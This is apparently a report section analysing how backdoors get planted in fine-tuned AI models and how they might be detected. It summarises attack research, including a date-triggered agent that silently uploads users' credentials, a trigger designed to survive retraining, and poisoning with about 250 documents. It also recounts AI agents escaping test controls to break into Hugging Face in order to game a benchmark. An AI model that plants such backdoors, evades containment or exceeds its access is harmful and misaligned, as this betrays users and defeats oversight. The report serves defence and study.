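Many security practitioners would probably ask why an insider would bother with a backdoor. In *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, Smith and Ingram (2025) of Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, argue that academic attacks on AI are often far removed from real operations and may fail in practice. For someone who already has access to a system, they think attacking the surrounding software is often more practical than attacking the model mathematically. They base this on other researchers' work and their own experience, and give no count of incidents.

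Part of their criticism applies less to insiders. They doubt that real attackers can use methods that depend on calculating gradients, which outsiders usually can't obtain. A customer's engineer doesn't face that obstacle, because the training service applies the gradients for them.

Their point that an insider has easier methods is harder to answer. Northwind's employee could edit a purchase order or change a line in the ordering software without training anything. A backdoor makes sense only if the company examines its orders and software more closely than its models. Some companies probably do, because accountants know how to audit orders and programmers know how to review code, but nobody can tell a model's purpose from its weights.

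The public record contains little evidence for the threat so far. Reese and colleagues acknowledge that few of the threats they describe have been used widely. None of the insider cases described here is a confirmed backdoor, and none involved a custom loss on a hosted service. But these cases are the kind that get noticed. The Beijing company discovered the deletion within a day because its system was visibly failing, whereas a company with a working backdoor in its model would see nothing unusual.

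## What can a cloud operator or a model supplier do?

An insider can plant a backdoor because colleagues trust their work, and the customer also has to trust companies it doesn't control. These companies have three roles: the operator that runs the training job, the publisher of the base model, and the seller of a customised model. Writers often call all three "the provider", but they act at different times, so a check on one may miss the other two.

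### Three roles behind one word

The operator holds the data, the machines and the weights throughout the job. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, list ways a dishonest operator could exploit this, several of which save money. The operator could bill for three passes over 100,000 examples and run one pass over half of them, or train a cheaper model than the one the customer chose. A backdoor saves no money, so the likelier motives are espionage or a bribe to an employee. Discovery would cost the company much more than it would cost an employee acting alone, because all the company's customers would wonder about their own models.

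The publisher of a base model takes no part in the customer's training and may not know that the customer exists. It can hardly target Northwind, the fictional distributor, but it can reach everyone who builds on the model. If the weights are public, the publisher can't recall them, so anyone who kept a copy still has the evidence.

The seller is usually a customer of somebody else's training service. Suppose Northwind buys a ready-made ordering agent from a small firm that trained it on Tinker. The firm chose the data and the loss function, and the operator ran the job as the firm asked. The seller could be trying to steal from the buyer, since the agent handles passwords and payments. A seller probably has the least to lose from being caught, because a firm with no reputation to protect can close its account and start again under another name.

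### An operator that trains dishonestly

If the operator also hosts the finished model, it has little need for a backdoor, because it can change individual answers as it delivers them. A backdoor is more useful when the customer downloads the weights and runs them elsewhere. It would also be useful to an employee who can access the training machines but not the systems that serve the model.

*BadNets* was the first detailed study of this kind of attacker, an outside trainer. Gu and colleagues began with handwritten digits, testing all 90 ways to make a model misread one digit as another when a single bright pixel appeared in the corner of the image. Errors on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the backdoor failed on at most 0.09 per cent of triggered images.

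They then trained a model on 8,612 images to find and classify American traffic signs. They planted a backdoor that made the model classify a stop sign as a speed-limit sign when the trigger, a sticker about the size of a Post-it note, was on it.

| Model | Clean accuracy, average of three sign types | Clean accuracy, speed-limit signs | Triggered stop signs read as speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
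| Honestly trained | 90.0% | 88.3% | Not applicable |
| Backdoored, yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Backdoored, picture of a bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Backdoored, picture of a flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

Gu and colleagues also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The model classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95 per cent confidence.

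"BadNets" concludes that the backdoored models would pass a customer's accuracy test because their average accuracy was close to the honest model's. But the average hid a 12-point drop in accuracy on clean speed-limit signs for the model with the bomb trigger. A customer who compared accuracy on each type of sign with an honestly trained model's would have noticed the drop, though a customer who outsources the training usually has no such model.

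These results are from 2017, and the models are tiny by current standards.

An operator can also wait until an honest training run has finished and then edit the weights. Hong and colleagues did this to image classifiers. They used only about 100 sample images to find neurons that the model could lose without becoming less accurate. They increased the weights leading into some of these neurons until the neurons responded strongly to the trigger and weakly to everything else. Then they strengthened the connections from those neurons to the class they wanted the model to predict.

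In tests on four image datasets and four types of network, their edited models gave that answer on at least 96 per cent of triggered images, and accuracy fell by less than 3 per cent. The attack needs no training data, and because nothing suspicious happens during training, even a perfect record of the run would not reveal it. The attack is less certain to work on a large language model, since Li and colleagues found that weight-editing attacks had become much less effective on modern open models.

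To help the backdoor survive further training, Hong and colleagues adjusted the chosen neurons so that their output on clean inputs was close to zero. Weights that contribute almost nothing to an answer get almost no gradient, so later fine-tuning on clean data leaves them nearly unchanged.

A single employee might do any of this without the company's knowledge. Jin and colleagues describe a malicious employee who adds poisoned examples to a customer's training set and removes them after the run. The customer's own copy of the data never contained those examples, so after the removal neither the customer nor the operator has a copy that does. The example is hypothetical, and they report no such incident.

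### What the undetectability theorems prove

Hong and colleagues argue that no defence will stop every handcrafted backdoor, because an attacker who knows the defence can design around it. Their analogy with malicious software makes this plausible but doesn't prove it. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Shafi Goldwasser and three co-authors, 2022) proves two kinds of result for some narrower cases.

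The first kind of backdoor can be added to any classifier, but it is only designed to stay hidden from a tester who can do no more than send inputs and read the answers. It relies on digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The dishonest trainer adds a component that checks the input for a hidden valid signature and changes the answer if it finds one. To find an input that triggers the backdoor, a tester would have to forge a signature. If secure digital signatures exist, no tester with a realistic amount of computing power can do that. Someone who can read the weights might still find the added component.

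The second kind of result covers even testers who have the weights and the training data. The main proof is for a simple method called random Fourier features, in which the first layer consists of random numbers and training adjusts only the layer after it. The dishonest trainer runs the training correctly but draws the random numbers from a secretly skewed distribution. To tell these numbers from honestly drawn ones, a tester would have to solve a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is too hard for any computer. A similar proof covers a network with one hidden layer of random weights, under a different assumption.

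If their assumptions hold, these theorems rule out a detector that finds every backdoor in every model. They don't show that a backdoor in an ordinary neural network can be hidden from someone who reads the weights, or that any backdoor described so far in this report is undetectable. The second proof also doesn't cover training a large language model from scratch, which changes the weights in every layer.

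The attack in the second result changes only the random numbers, so a training audit that checks every later calculation but lets the trainer choose those numbers would pass the backdoored model.

### Repeating the training at several clouds

A customer who can't inspect an operator's machines can ask other operators to do the same work. Jia, Wyllie and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training*, turned this idea into a test. It has four steps:

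1. The customer picks one cloud to run the whole job, divides the job into shorter stretches, and downloads the weights after each stretch.
2. For some stretches, chosen without warning, the customer sends the same starting weights and instructions to several other clouds.
3. The customer measures how differently each pair of returned models behaves.
4. Honest clouds should return models that behave almost alike. The customer looks for the tightest group of distances and uses a statistical test to check whether the main cloud belongs with it.

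With 16 clouds, there are 120 pairs of models. If eight clouds are honest, 28 of those pairs are between two honest clouds, and the distances between the models in these pairs should be small and similar. An honest main cloud should therefore have a small distance to each of the seven other honest clouds. A cloud that added a backdoor has trained its model on a second task, so its model should be further from all the honest clouds' models.

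Two honest runs never match exactly, because they may process the examples in a different order and the hardware rounds numbers differently. These differences build up less over shorter stretches of training. When Jia and colleagues measured the distance between two models by comparing their weights directly, a malicious cloud could hide by training with a very small step size. They preferred a measure called Zest, which covers up random parts of sample inputs and compares how the two models' answers change.

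The main experiments used image classifiers and eight malicious clouds, each with its own backdoor, alongside eight honest ones. Over 15 runs, the test classified 239 of 240 clouds correctly, which is the 99.6 per cent in the paper's abstract. The abstract describes this as the share of malicious clouds identified, but the detailed results show that the test identified all of them and wrongly flagged one honest cloud. That is arguably a better result for a customer, though accusing an honest supplier is also a serious mistake.

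Jia and colleagues also tried attackers who knew about the test and trained their backdoored models to imitate a clean one. These models came closer to the honest group but didn't reach it.

The method makes strong assumptions. The customer needs several independent clouds, has to estimate what share of them is honest, and must assume the malicious ones don't cooperate or use the same backdoor. The standard version of the test needed at least six honest clouds to stay above 95 per cent accuracy. Jia and colleagues got it to work with three clouds by sending each one the same job five times, but they warn that this could create new weaknesses.

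It also costs a lot. If the customer repeats m stretches of k steps and uses n clouds in total, the extra training is

m × k × (n − 1) steps

If the job has T steps and the attacker tampers with only one, the chance that the customer repeats the stretch containing it is mk/T. Their example job has 45 stretches of 2,000 steps. With 12 clouds and five repeated stretches, the extra work is 5 × 2,000 × 11 = 110,000 steps, more than the 90,000 in the job itself. The chance of catching a single tampered step is only 5/45, or 11 per cent. The customer's chances improve if the attacker has to keep reinforcing the backdoor. If ten of the 45 stretches contained tampering, five chosen at random would include at least one of them 73 per cent of the time.

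The method has further problems for hosted language models. Zest works only on classifiers, and Jia and colleagues know of no equivalent for models that write text. Their one language experiment used a small model that sorted news articles, and the test gave the correct result for all five clouds. The customer also needs to be able to move the weights between clouds, which is possible with an open model on Tinker but not with Nova or Gemini, which only their owners can train. Every cloud that repeats the work also receives a copy of the customer's data.

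### Auditing a single operator

Jin and colleagues designed AFTUNE for the case where only one operator has the weights and the customer never sees them. Hong and colleagues had suggested that an outside trainer should supply a mathematical proof of honest computation, but Jin and colleagues say such proofs are still far too slow for large models. One system added up to 15 minutes of work for a single token from a model with 13 billion parameters.

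AFTUNE replaces the complete proof with spot checks. It divides training into blocks, for example four layers of the model over eight training steps. While the job runs, the operator stores the values that enter and leave each block. The operator also sends the customer a hash of these values, a short fingerprint that would change if anybody altered them.

After the run, the customer chooses some blocks to check. The operator loads each one into a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of a processor that can prove to an outsider which program it is running. The program checks the stored values against the fingerprints, repeats the calculation, and reports whether the results agree. The weights never leave the operator's machines. Because the operator sends all the fingerprints before the customer chooses, it can't know which blocks it must compute correctly to pass the check.

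If an operator tampers with a share q of the blocks and the customer checks s blocks at random, the probability that the customer misses the tampering is about (1 − q)^s. With a tenth of the blocks affected and ten checks, that is 0.9¹⁰, or 35 per cent, so the customer has a 65 per cent chance of detecting it.

Backdoors can affect far fewer blocks than that. The table gives calculated detection rates for Llama-3.1-8B trained on 2,048 examples, assuming that checking a tampered block always exposes it.

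| What the operator does | Blocks the customer checks | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Skips a quarter of the training steps | 5%, at random | 87.3% |
| Replaces 10% of the examples with poisoned ones | 20%, at random | 35.9% |
| Replaces 10% of the examples with poisoned ones | 10%, all where data enters the model | 97.8% |
| Changes 10% of the weights at one step | 50%, at random | 50.0% |

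The 97.8 per cent in the third row fits the paper's formula only if the customer checks a tenth of all the blocks in the run, which would include more than four-fifths of the blocks where data enters. A customer who checked a tenth of those entry blocks would catch the attack only about a fifth of the time.

The last row is closest to a handcrafted backdoor. The customer can catch an edit confined to one block only by checking that block, so the chance of detection equals the share of blocks checked. A cautious customer can check them all. For this model, that would take about an hour and three-quarters if the blocks were checked one after another, compared with 76 seconds for the training. The operator can check many blocks at once without occupying the GPUs.

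In that set-up, recording the evidence slowed training by 21 per cent and used 146 gigabytes of storage. With AdamW, a more common training method, it slowed training by 33 per cent and used 207 gigabytes. LoRA training slowed by about 16 per cent. This overhead seems acceptable for a sensitive model, although storage grows with the length of the run.

AFTUNE can check the model's answers after training in a similar way, which matters because an operator could train one model and serve another. For these checks, the model has to calculate with 32-bit numbers, because the rounding errors of the usual 16-bit format were about as large as some of the changes an attacker would need to make.

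The scheme requires the operator to change its training software, store the evidence and provide the trusted hardware, and a company that meant to cheat would presumably refuse. So the scheme is probably most useful to an honest operator that wants to reassure its customers or catch a rogue employee.

### A base model that arrives with a backdoor

Both checks compare the training with the customer's instructions, but they don't test whether the starting weights already contain a backdoor. In Jia and colleagues' experiments, clouds passed the check when they honestly continued training a model that was already backdoored. AFTUNE proves that training began from the model whose fingerprint the operator published. Jin and colleagues point out that the operator publishes the fingerprint before signing a contract, so it can't have prepared the base model for one particular customer. It could still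 have put in a backdoor that targets all its customers.

Customers may erase a publisher's backdoor when they train the model again, because none of their examples contains the trigger and so nothing reinforces the backdoor.

In 2017, Gu and colleagues tested whether a backdoor survives retraining by adapting their backdoored American traffic-sign model to recognise Swedish signs. The new model was 74.9 per cent accurate on clean images and 61.6 per cent on triggered ones. A model without the backdoor scored 70.2 per cent on the same triggered images, so the backdoor lowered accuracy by 8.6 points. The often-quoted drop of 25 per cent comes from a stronger version, in which they multiplied the weights leading into the neurons that detected the trigger by 20. That model scored 45.1 per cent on triggered images, but its clean accuracy also fell to 68.3 per cent, compared with 72.7 per cent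 for the model without the backdoor. The retraining was fairly limited, because it left the early layers of the network unchanged.

Cui, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, designed a backdoor for language models that is meant to survive. Their method, P-Trojan, chooses the trigger so that training on the clean task also helps the backdoor. As with the blind attack, let g₁ be the gradient of the main task and g₂ the gradient of the backdoor. When the customer takes a small training step on the main task, the backdoor loss changes by about

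−η g₁·g₂

If the two gradients point in similar directions, the product is positive and the customer's own training strengthens the backdoor. P-Trojan searches for trigger words that make the directions as similar as possible, then trains the model on a mixture of clean and poisoned examples.

In one comparison, an ordinary trigger made of rare words had a gradient similarity of 0.20, where 1 means identical directions. Further training on clean data reduced the trigger's success rate from 100 to 70 per cent. P-Trojan's trigger had a similarity of 0.60 and stayed at 100 per cent. The formula can't fully explain this difference, because 0.20 is also positive and should have helped the first backdoor a little. Cui and colleagues measure the gradients at the output of the model's last layer, which is only a rough guide to what happens in the weights. Their theoretical guarantee that the backdoor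 survives also contains a term that grows with the size of the weight change, so it holds only when the customer changes the model slightly.

The main experiments simulate a customer who trains the model first on clean film reviews, then on programming and maths problems, with some film reviews mixed in to preserve the earlier skill. The backdoor made the model refuse to answer when a film review contained the trigger. The table shows attack success rates for the two larger models.

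| Model and type of backdoor | At release | After clean film reviews | After code and maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, rare-word trigger | 46% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, trigger chosen only for immediate success | 100% | 4% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, direct edit of the weights | 53% | 54% | 52% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, P-Trojan | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| LLaMA3.2-1B, rare-word trigger | 87% | 4% | 2% |
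| LLaMA3.2-1B, trigger chosen only for immediate success | 100% | 77% | 29% |
| LLaMA3.2-1B, direct edit of the weights | 49% | 53% | 55% |
| LLaMA3.2-1B, P-Trojan | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Ordinary fine-tuning almost completely removed a simple backdoor, but not one designed to last. The direct edit worked only about half the time, but later training did not weaken it.

P-Trojan's perfect score depends partly on the film reviews in the second round of training. Without them, its success rate on Qwen2.5-1.5B fell to 67 per cent, and the model also got worse at judging reviews. A customer who includes such data to keep the model's existing skills may therefore preserve the backdoor too.

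The backdoor also made the model worse at maths. After both rounds, the P-Trojan version of Qwen2.5-1.5B solved 41 per cent of the problems, while a clean model with the same training solved 59 per cent. A customer with only the backdoored model could not have made this comparison. The largest model in these experiments had 1.5 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the much larger models that companies usually fine-tune.

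### A seller's agent that makes hidden tool calls

A seller doesn't face this difficulty if the buyer uses the model as delivered. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) shows what such a seller could hide in an agent, a model that carries out tasks by running commands on a computer. In the paper, the attacker trains and publishes the model, and the victim chooses it for its benchmark scores.

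They generated about 9,000 conversations in which an assistant completes programming tasks, and made two versions of each. In the clean version, the system date is before 2026 and the assistant runs the right command. In the poisoned version, the year is 2026 and the assistant also runs a command that uploads the user's credentials. The assistant's written reply is the same in both versions, so it never mentions the upload.

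They trained two Qwen3 models on the mixture with LoRA and an ordinary loss. As a control, they trained the same models on the clean conversations alone. The table gives results on 1,000 requests with the trigger and 1,000 without it.

| Measure | Qwen3-4B, clean → poisoned | Qwen3-8B, clean → poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| Right command on ordinary requests | 87.7% → 88.0% | 87.5% → 89.3% |
| Hidden upload with the trigger | 0% → 99.6% | 0% → 99.7% |
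| Hidden upload without the trigger | 0% → 0.3% | 0% → 0.6% |
| Triggered replies that mention the upload | Not applicable → 0% | Not applicable → 0% |

About 96 per cent of the hidden uploads ran alongside the command the user wanted, so the task still got done. The training examples alone were enough to teach the models not to mention the uploads. When Pallakonda and colleagues showed the original model, without this training, the same upload in a conversation, it mentioned the upload in more than 90 per cent of its replies. A further round of reinforcement learning that rewarded the hidden call hardly changed the success rate.

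This trigger depends on the date, so nobody has to insert it into the model's input. A buyer who tested the agent in 2025 would have found nothing wrong, but from 1 January 2026 almost every request would have sent out the user's credentials. Such frequent uploads are easier to notice, but the attacker may need only one to succeed.

The number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. In 161 training runs on the smaller model, no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, regardless of the number of clean ones. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the agent often made the hidden call even without the trigger. Near the threshold, the outcome depended partly on chance. Four runs that differed only in their random starting point ended with almost the same loss, but their success rates ranged from 23 to 99.7 per cent. A seller would have to test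 the finished models to find out which ones worked.

The buyer's benchmarks would have done little to reveal the poisoning. Across 18 standard tests, the poisoned 8-billion-parameter models scored between 0.1 points below and 0.6 points above the original model. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models scored about 6 points below their original. A careful buyer might question that drop, but honest fine-tuning can also cause a similar one. Pallakonda and colleagues had more success with detection methods based on the agent's actions.

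The SilentCall experiment tested only one hidden command, and the seller did not need a custom loss. The operator would have passed an audit, because the training followed the seller's instructions exactly. The audit could still help a buyer who also demanded the training data, since its record would link the finished weights to that data. The upload command appears in every poisoned example, so a simple search for commands that send files elsewhere would probably find it.

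## What can an outsider do?

An outsider first has to get some of the access an insider already has. They can leave poisoned data where the customer or the model supplier will collect it, compromise software the training relies on, steal a login, or exploit a flaw in the operator's platform. Stealing an engineer's password lets them do almost everything the engineer can, while poisoning data doesn't let them see the training at all.

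### Poisoned data

Developers train language models largely on text from the public web, where anyone can publish. Earlier studies assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed share of this text, such as 0.1 per cent. Larger models train on more text, so on that assumption they would be harder to poison.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the training data. The researchers came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens per parameter, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data. They varied the amount of clean text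 for the two smaller sizes and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

The planted behaviour was simply to write gibberish after the trigger. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text. They counted a backdoor as working if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger.

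The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, raising perplexity by more than 200, but it did not work with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest, which trained on more than 20 times as much clean text.

A short calculation suggests why the share matters so little. Suppose n of the N training examples are poisoned and the training goes through the data once. On average, the backdoor has a weight of n/N in the loss, and the number of updates grows in proportion to N. Over the whole run, the total weight on the backdoor is therefore proportional to

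(n/N) × N = n

With ten times as much clean data, the backdoor examples have a tenth of the weight in each update, but there are ten times as many updates. The clean examples do little to undo the backdoor because they don't contain the trigger.

In a separate experiment, Souly and colleagues took a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Further training on clean text slowly weakened this backdoor. They also found that an attacker needed more poisoned examples when many fell in the same batch, perhaps because the model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour.

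The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger followed them. The number of poisoned examples largely determined the attack success rate, even when the number of clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000. The result was similar with GPT-3.5-turbo on OpenAI's fine-tuning API, so poisoned data can work on a hosted service. But the researchers uploaded that data as customers. An outsider would have to get poisoned examples into somebody else's dataset, for instance by infiltrating a contractor that writes training examples. Northwind, the fictional distributor, trains on 200 of its own past decisions, which leaves an outsider few opportunities.

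Someone who poisons web text also doesn't know which documents will pass the developer's filters, sees no intermediate outputs, and can test only the released model. They can't easily target a single customer either.

A backdoor from web text also has to survive the safety training that follows and then the customer's own fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether their gibberish backdoor would, and they describe earlier findings on this as inconclusive. It's also unclear whether 250 documents would be enough for a more complicated behaviour. The hidden uploads in the SilentCall experiment needed at least 750 poisoned examples, but that experiment fine-tuned existing models, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

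### A compromised software dependency

Training programs use a lot of software that their authors didn't write, including the runtime, which carries out the model's calculations on a particular processor. Many runtimes accept extensions from other companies, because no single developer can support every kind of chip. These extensions need direct access to the numbers in memory to run fast.

In *(A)iSpy*, Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) built a malicious extension, AiSpy, that uses this access to read tensors during training and change some of them. It can monitor training and wait for a particular example to arrive. The blind attack also relied on tampered code, but its attacker wrote the loss once and could not react to events during training.

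The backdoor attack needs an extension inside the runtime and an attacker outside it, who may also be the extension's author. The attacker puts at least one poisoned image into the training data and later shows the trigger to the finished model. The extension and the attacker must share a secret set beforehand, because the extension has no information about which images the attacker poisoned and the attacker can't see the training.

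The attacker uses the secret to add a faint noise pattern to the poisoned image, and the extension looks for this pattern in each batch. When it finds the image, it removes the noise so that the model learns only the trigger. It then repeats the image in later batches and enlarges its gradient. If p is the original share of poisoned images, k the number of repeats and s the factor that enlarges the gradient, the effective share is

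p × k × s

With 200 repeats and a factor of 5, one image counts for as much as 1,000. Rahaman and colleagues calculate that this raises a share of the training data from 0.02 per cent to 20 per cent. But one image in CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 training images, is only 0.002 per cent of the data, so its effective share would be 2 per cent. For one image in ImageNet, it would be below 0.1 per cent. The paper describes a way for the extension to increase the repeats for larger datasets, so the ImageNet test may have used more than 200.

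The experiments amplified two existing backdoor attacks, the visible square from *BadNets* and WaNet's slight warping of the image. The table shows attack success rates with a single poisoned image.

| Image dataset | BadNets alone → with AiSpy | WaNet alone → with AiSpy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.3% → 97.2% | 3.2% → 97.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.2% → 94.7% | 1.2% → 96.1% |
| ImageNet | 0.1% → 92.9% | 1.2% → 92.0% |

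The paper claims more than 97 per cent on all three datasets, but its results support this only for CIFAR-10. The effect is still very large, and accuracy on clean images fell by less than 2 per cent.

Rahaman and colleagues ran these tests as scripts on NVIDIA RTX A6000 graphics processors. They then built the attack into the widely used ONNX Runtime and got success rates of 97.1, 94.8 and 92.8 per cent on the three datasets. The victim model was a small image classifier, and they report no test on a hosted training service. The noise pattern relies on inputs whose values can change slightly, such as pixels or sound, so the method would need some adaptation for text.

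On a hosted service, the danger would depend on whose machine the extension reached. In a custom training job, the customer's container usually brings its own packages, so a malicious package could run beside the model and access its gradients. With a training API, the customer's laptop has only the client software. A malicious package there could steal the login or add examples to the requests, but it would not have access to the gradients or activations. To do what AiSpy does, an outsider would have to compromise the operator's software, which could affect many customers at once.

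AiSpy can also steal training settings, such as the learning rate and batch size. In tests on five language models with up to 7 billion parameters, the extension hid the settings in the finished model's weights, and the attacker recovered them without error in all 57 runs. A different version trained the models to reveal the settings in answers to nine innocent-looking questions. A competitor with these settings could avoid a long and expensive search for good ones.

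Outsiders have compromised real dependencies. Rahaman and colleagues cite XZ Utils, a common compression tool, and LiteLLM, a package that developers use to connect to language models. They describe the LiteLLM attack as credential theft. It shows that outsiders can get malicious code into AI developers' software, but it isn't evidence that anyone has used such code to change a model during training.

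### A stolen account

An outsider who has a customer's login can skip much of this work. *Becoming the trainer*, by Brett Hawkins of IBM's X-Force Red, describes attacks on machine-learning systems that he and his colleagues have carried out at companies' request to test their defences. All these attacks begin with valid credentials, which attackers often get through phishing or find in public code.

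A stolen login could give an outsider the same choices of data and loss function as the engineer who owns it. What the outsider can do depends on that engineer's permissions. On SageMaker, Hawkins needed only read permission to copy a model, but he needed write permission for the storage to replace one. A company that gives most staff read-only access therefore makes tampering harder, though a thief can still copy the model.

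For an attacker, stealing access to a company's source code system is sometimes more useful than stealing its cloud account. In one scenario, an attacker with this access changed a file in a training project, and a SageMaker machine later fetched the new version and ran it. Hawkins used this to take control of the machine. Someone with the same access could presumably change the loss function, and the job would then run under an honest engineer's account.

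Even with a login, the outsider lacks much of what an insider knows, such as which tests a model must pass, which colleague reviews it, and which supplier names appear in Northwind's orders. The outsider can search files and messages for this information, but each search gives the company another chance to notice the intrusion. They may also lose access at any time, for example if the engineer changes the password.

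### Flaws in the training platform

A flaw in the operator's platform can help an outsider even if every customer protects its passwords. *ModeLeak*, by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes two such flaws in Google's Vertex AI. The Hacker News (2024) reported the findings that November.

One flaw was that Vertex AI ran each custom training job under a service account (an identity for software) with far more access than the job needed. Anyone who could submit a job could use it to read and export data they could not open from their own account. An outsider would still need a login to submit a job, so the flaw mainly increased what an attacker could do with a stolen account.

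The other flaw could affect a customer who deployed a malicious model from a public site. Code packaged with the model could copy every other model deployed in the same project, including the adapters of fine-tuned language models, which Google did not let customers export. Unit 42 demonstrated both flaws in its own test environment, and Google fixed them.

*Pickle in the Middle* (Hadad, 2026) describes a more recently discovered attack that required neither a login nor a malicious download. Google's Vertex AI software for Python did not check who owned the storage location where it sent a customer's model, so an outsider who knew the customer's project ID could intercept the upload and substitute another file. The attack worked only if the customer relied on the default storage location and hadn't already created it. Hadad, who also works at Unit 42, reported the flaw to Google on 5 March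 2026, and Google completed its fixes on 15 April.

The next table separates the access that these tests demonstrated from the changes that the testers actually made.

| Test | Access demonstrated | Tampering demonstrated |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen accounts on SageMaker and Azure ML (Hawkins) | Copied models; ran commands on a SageMaker machine | Replaced model files with files that ran the attacker's code |
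| Excessive permissions for training jobs (Unit 42) | Read and exported stored data | None reported, although the permissions included writing to storage |
| Malicious deployed model (Unit 42) | Copied the project's other deployed models and adapters | None; attempts to create, change or delete resources failed |
| Unchecked storage location (Hadad) | Took login tokens; read models from other deployments | Replaced a model during upload with a file that ran code |

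Hawkins and Hadad both call replacing a file "model poisoning", but neither trained a backdoor. Their files contained a program that ran as soon as a machine loaded the model. The tests do show that an outsider could deliver a backdoored model, since someone who can substitute such a file could also substitute that. A backdoored model would be harder to prepare, because Hadad had about two and a half seconds to make the substitution, far too little time to train a backdoor into the customer's own model. The outsider would need a similar model ready in advance, and the customer might notice that it performed differently.

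Google does not treat every finding of this kind as a flaw to fix. BeyondMachines' *Google Vertex AI Flaws Allow Low-Privileged Users to Hijack Service Agents* reports that the security company XM Cyber studied two other parts of Vertex AI and found that people with permission only to view a project could gain control over much more of it. Google reportedly considers the services to be working as intended. After another Unit 42 study, this one of AI agents on the platform, Google revised its documentation to explain how Vertex AI uses accounts and resources.

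### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents attacked Hugging Face as outsiders. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), several of its models got past controls meant to keep them off the internet during internal cybersecurity tests, then broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for other developers. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), the research institute METR later found that roughly 700 agents had taken part over six days.

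Many customers download their base models from Hugging Face, so an intruder who could alter those models might reach many training jobs. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) states that the company found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (small applications hosted on its site). *Hugging Face hit by AI agent intrusion in production* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the company also checked the packages and container images it publishes and found them clean.

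The agents did get into other parts of the company. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) lists five customer datasets, internal credentials, a database, computing clusters and some source-code repositories. Dubach cautions that the absence of an unauthorised software release doesn't prove the agents couldn't have made one. The public evidence therefore supports unauthorised access but not tampering with a hosted model.

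The agents' aim also makes tampering less likely. Fortune (2026) reported in July that they were looking for answers that would help them pass a hacking benchmark, and METR likewise concluded in a later review that their aim was to get past the evaluation. A backdoor in someone else's model would not have helped with that.

### When a backdoor is better than theft

An outsider who wants to make money quickly has little reason to plant a backdoor. A stolen model or dataset is useful immediately, and it keeps its value even if the victim later deletes the original. Theft can also require fewer permissions than planting a backdoor, as Hawkins found on SageMaker.

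An attacker who wants to extort the victim also has little reason to prefer a backdoor to stealing data. The victim can't get stolen data back, but it can respond to a backdoor threat by returning to an older version of the model. The attacker could even make the threat without planting a backdoor, because the victim would find it hard to prove that the model didn't have one.

A spy who wants a company's existing records can copy them, but one who wants next year's records needs a method that still works after the company changes its passwords. A backdoored agent could provide this if it had access to new records and a way to send them out, as the agents in the SilentCall experiment did with their users' credentials. An ordinary malicious program left on a server could also work and would probably be easier to build, but security staff know better how to look for one.

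A backdoor is most useful to an outsider when the model will be used in places they can't access. Suppose a small firm fine-tunes ordering agents and sells them to a hundred distributors, and an outsider has access to the firm's training account for one week. They could steal the firm's own data, but a backdoor in the next version might reach all hundred buyers. Malicious code in the model file could reach them too, unless the buyers use a file format that can't contain code. A trained backdoor would still work in that format because it consists of ordinary weights.

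Several things have to go right after the outsider loses access. The firm has to release the altered model, the backdoor has to survive any further training, and the trigger has to reach the model. If each had an independent 60 per cent chance, the chance of all three would be

0.6³ ≈ 0.22

The outsider can improve these odds by choosing a trigger they can deliver themselves. For example, if the agents read messages from suppliers, the outsider could send one containing the trigger. Northwind's model receives only the company's own stock records, so an outsider would have to guess a product or supplier name that was likely to appear in them.

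## How can a planted backdoor be prevented or found?

Preventing a backdoor mostly means controlling who can change the training. Finding one afterwards is harder, because the defender usually doesn't know the trigger. Each defence also depends on who applies it and what they can see.

### Before training

At Northwind, the fictional distributor, one employee chose the examples, wrote the loss function, picked the test products and deployed the model. The company could divide this work. A colleague who reads the training code before the job runs has a fair chance of finding a backdoor planted through the loss. If someone else picks the test products and decides whether to deploy the model, an employee who wanted to favour one supplier would need an accomplice or luck to get a backdoored model into use.

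Code review helps only if the company trains with the code the colleague read. A company can easily get this wrong with a training API, because the training program runs on the customer's own computer. Northwind could run approved code from a shared machine the engineer can't alter, under a login the engineer doesn't have. A small company may have only one person who can read a loss function, so it would have to pay an outside reviewer.

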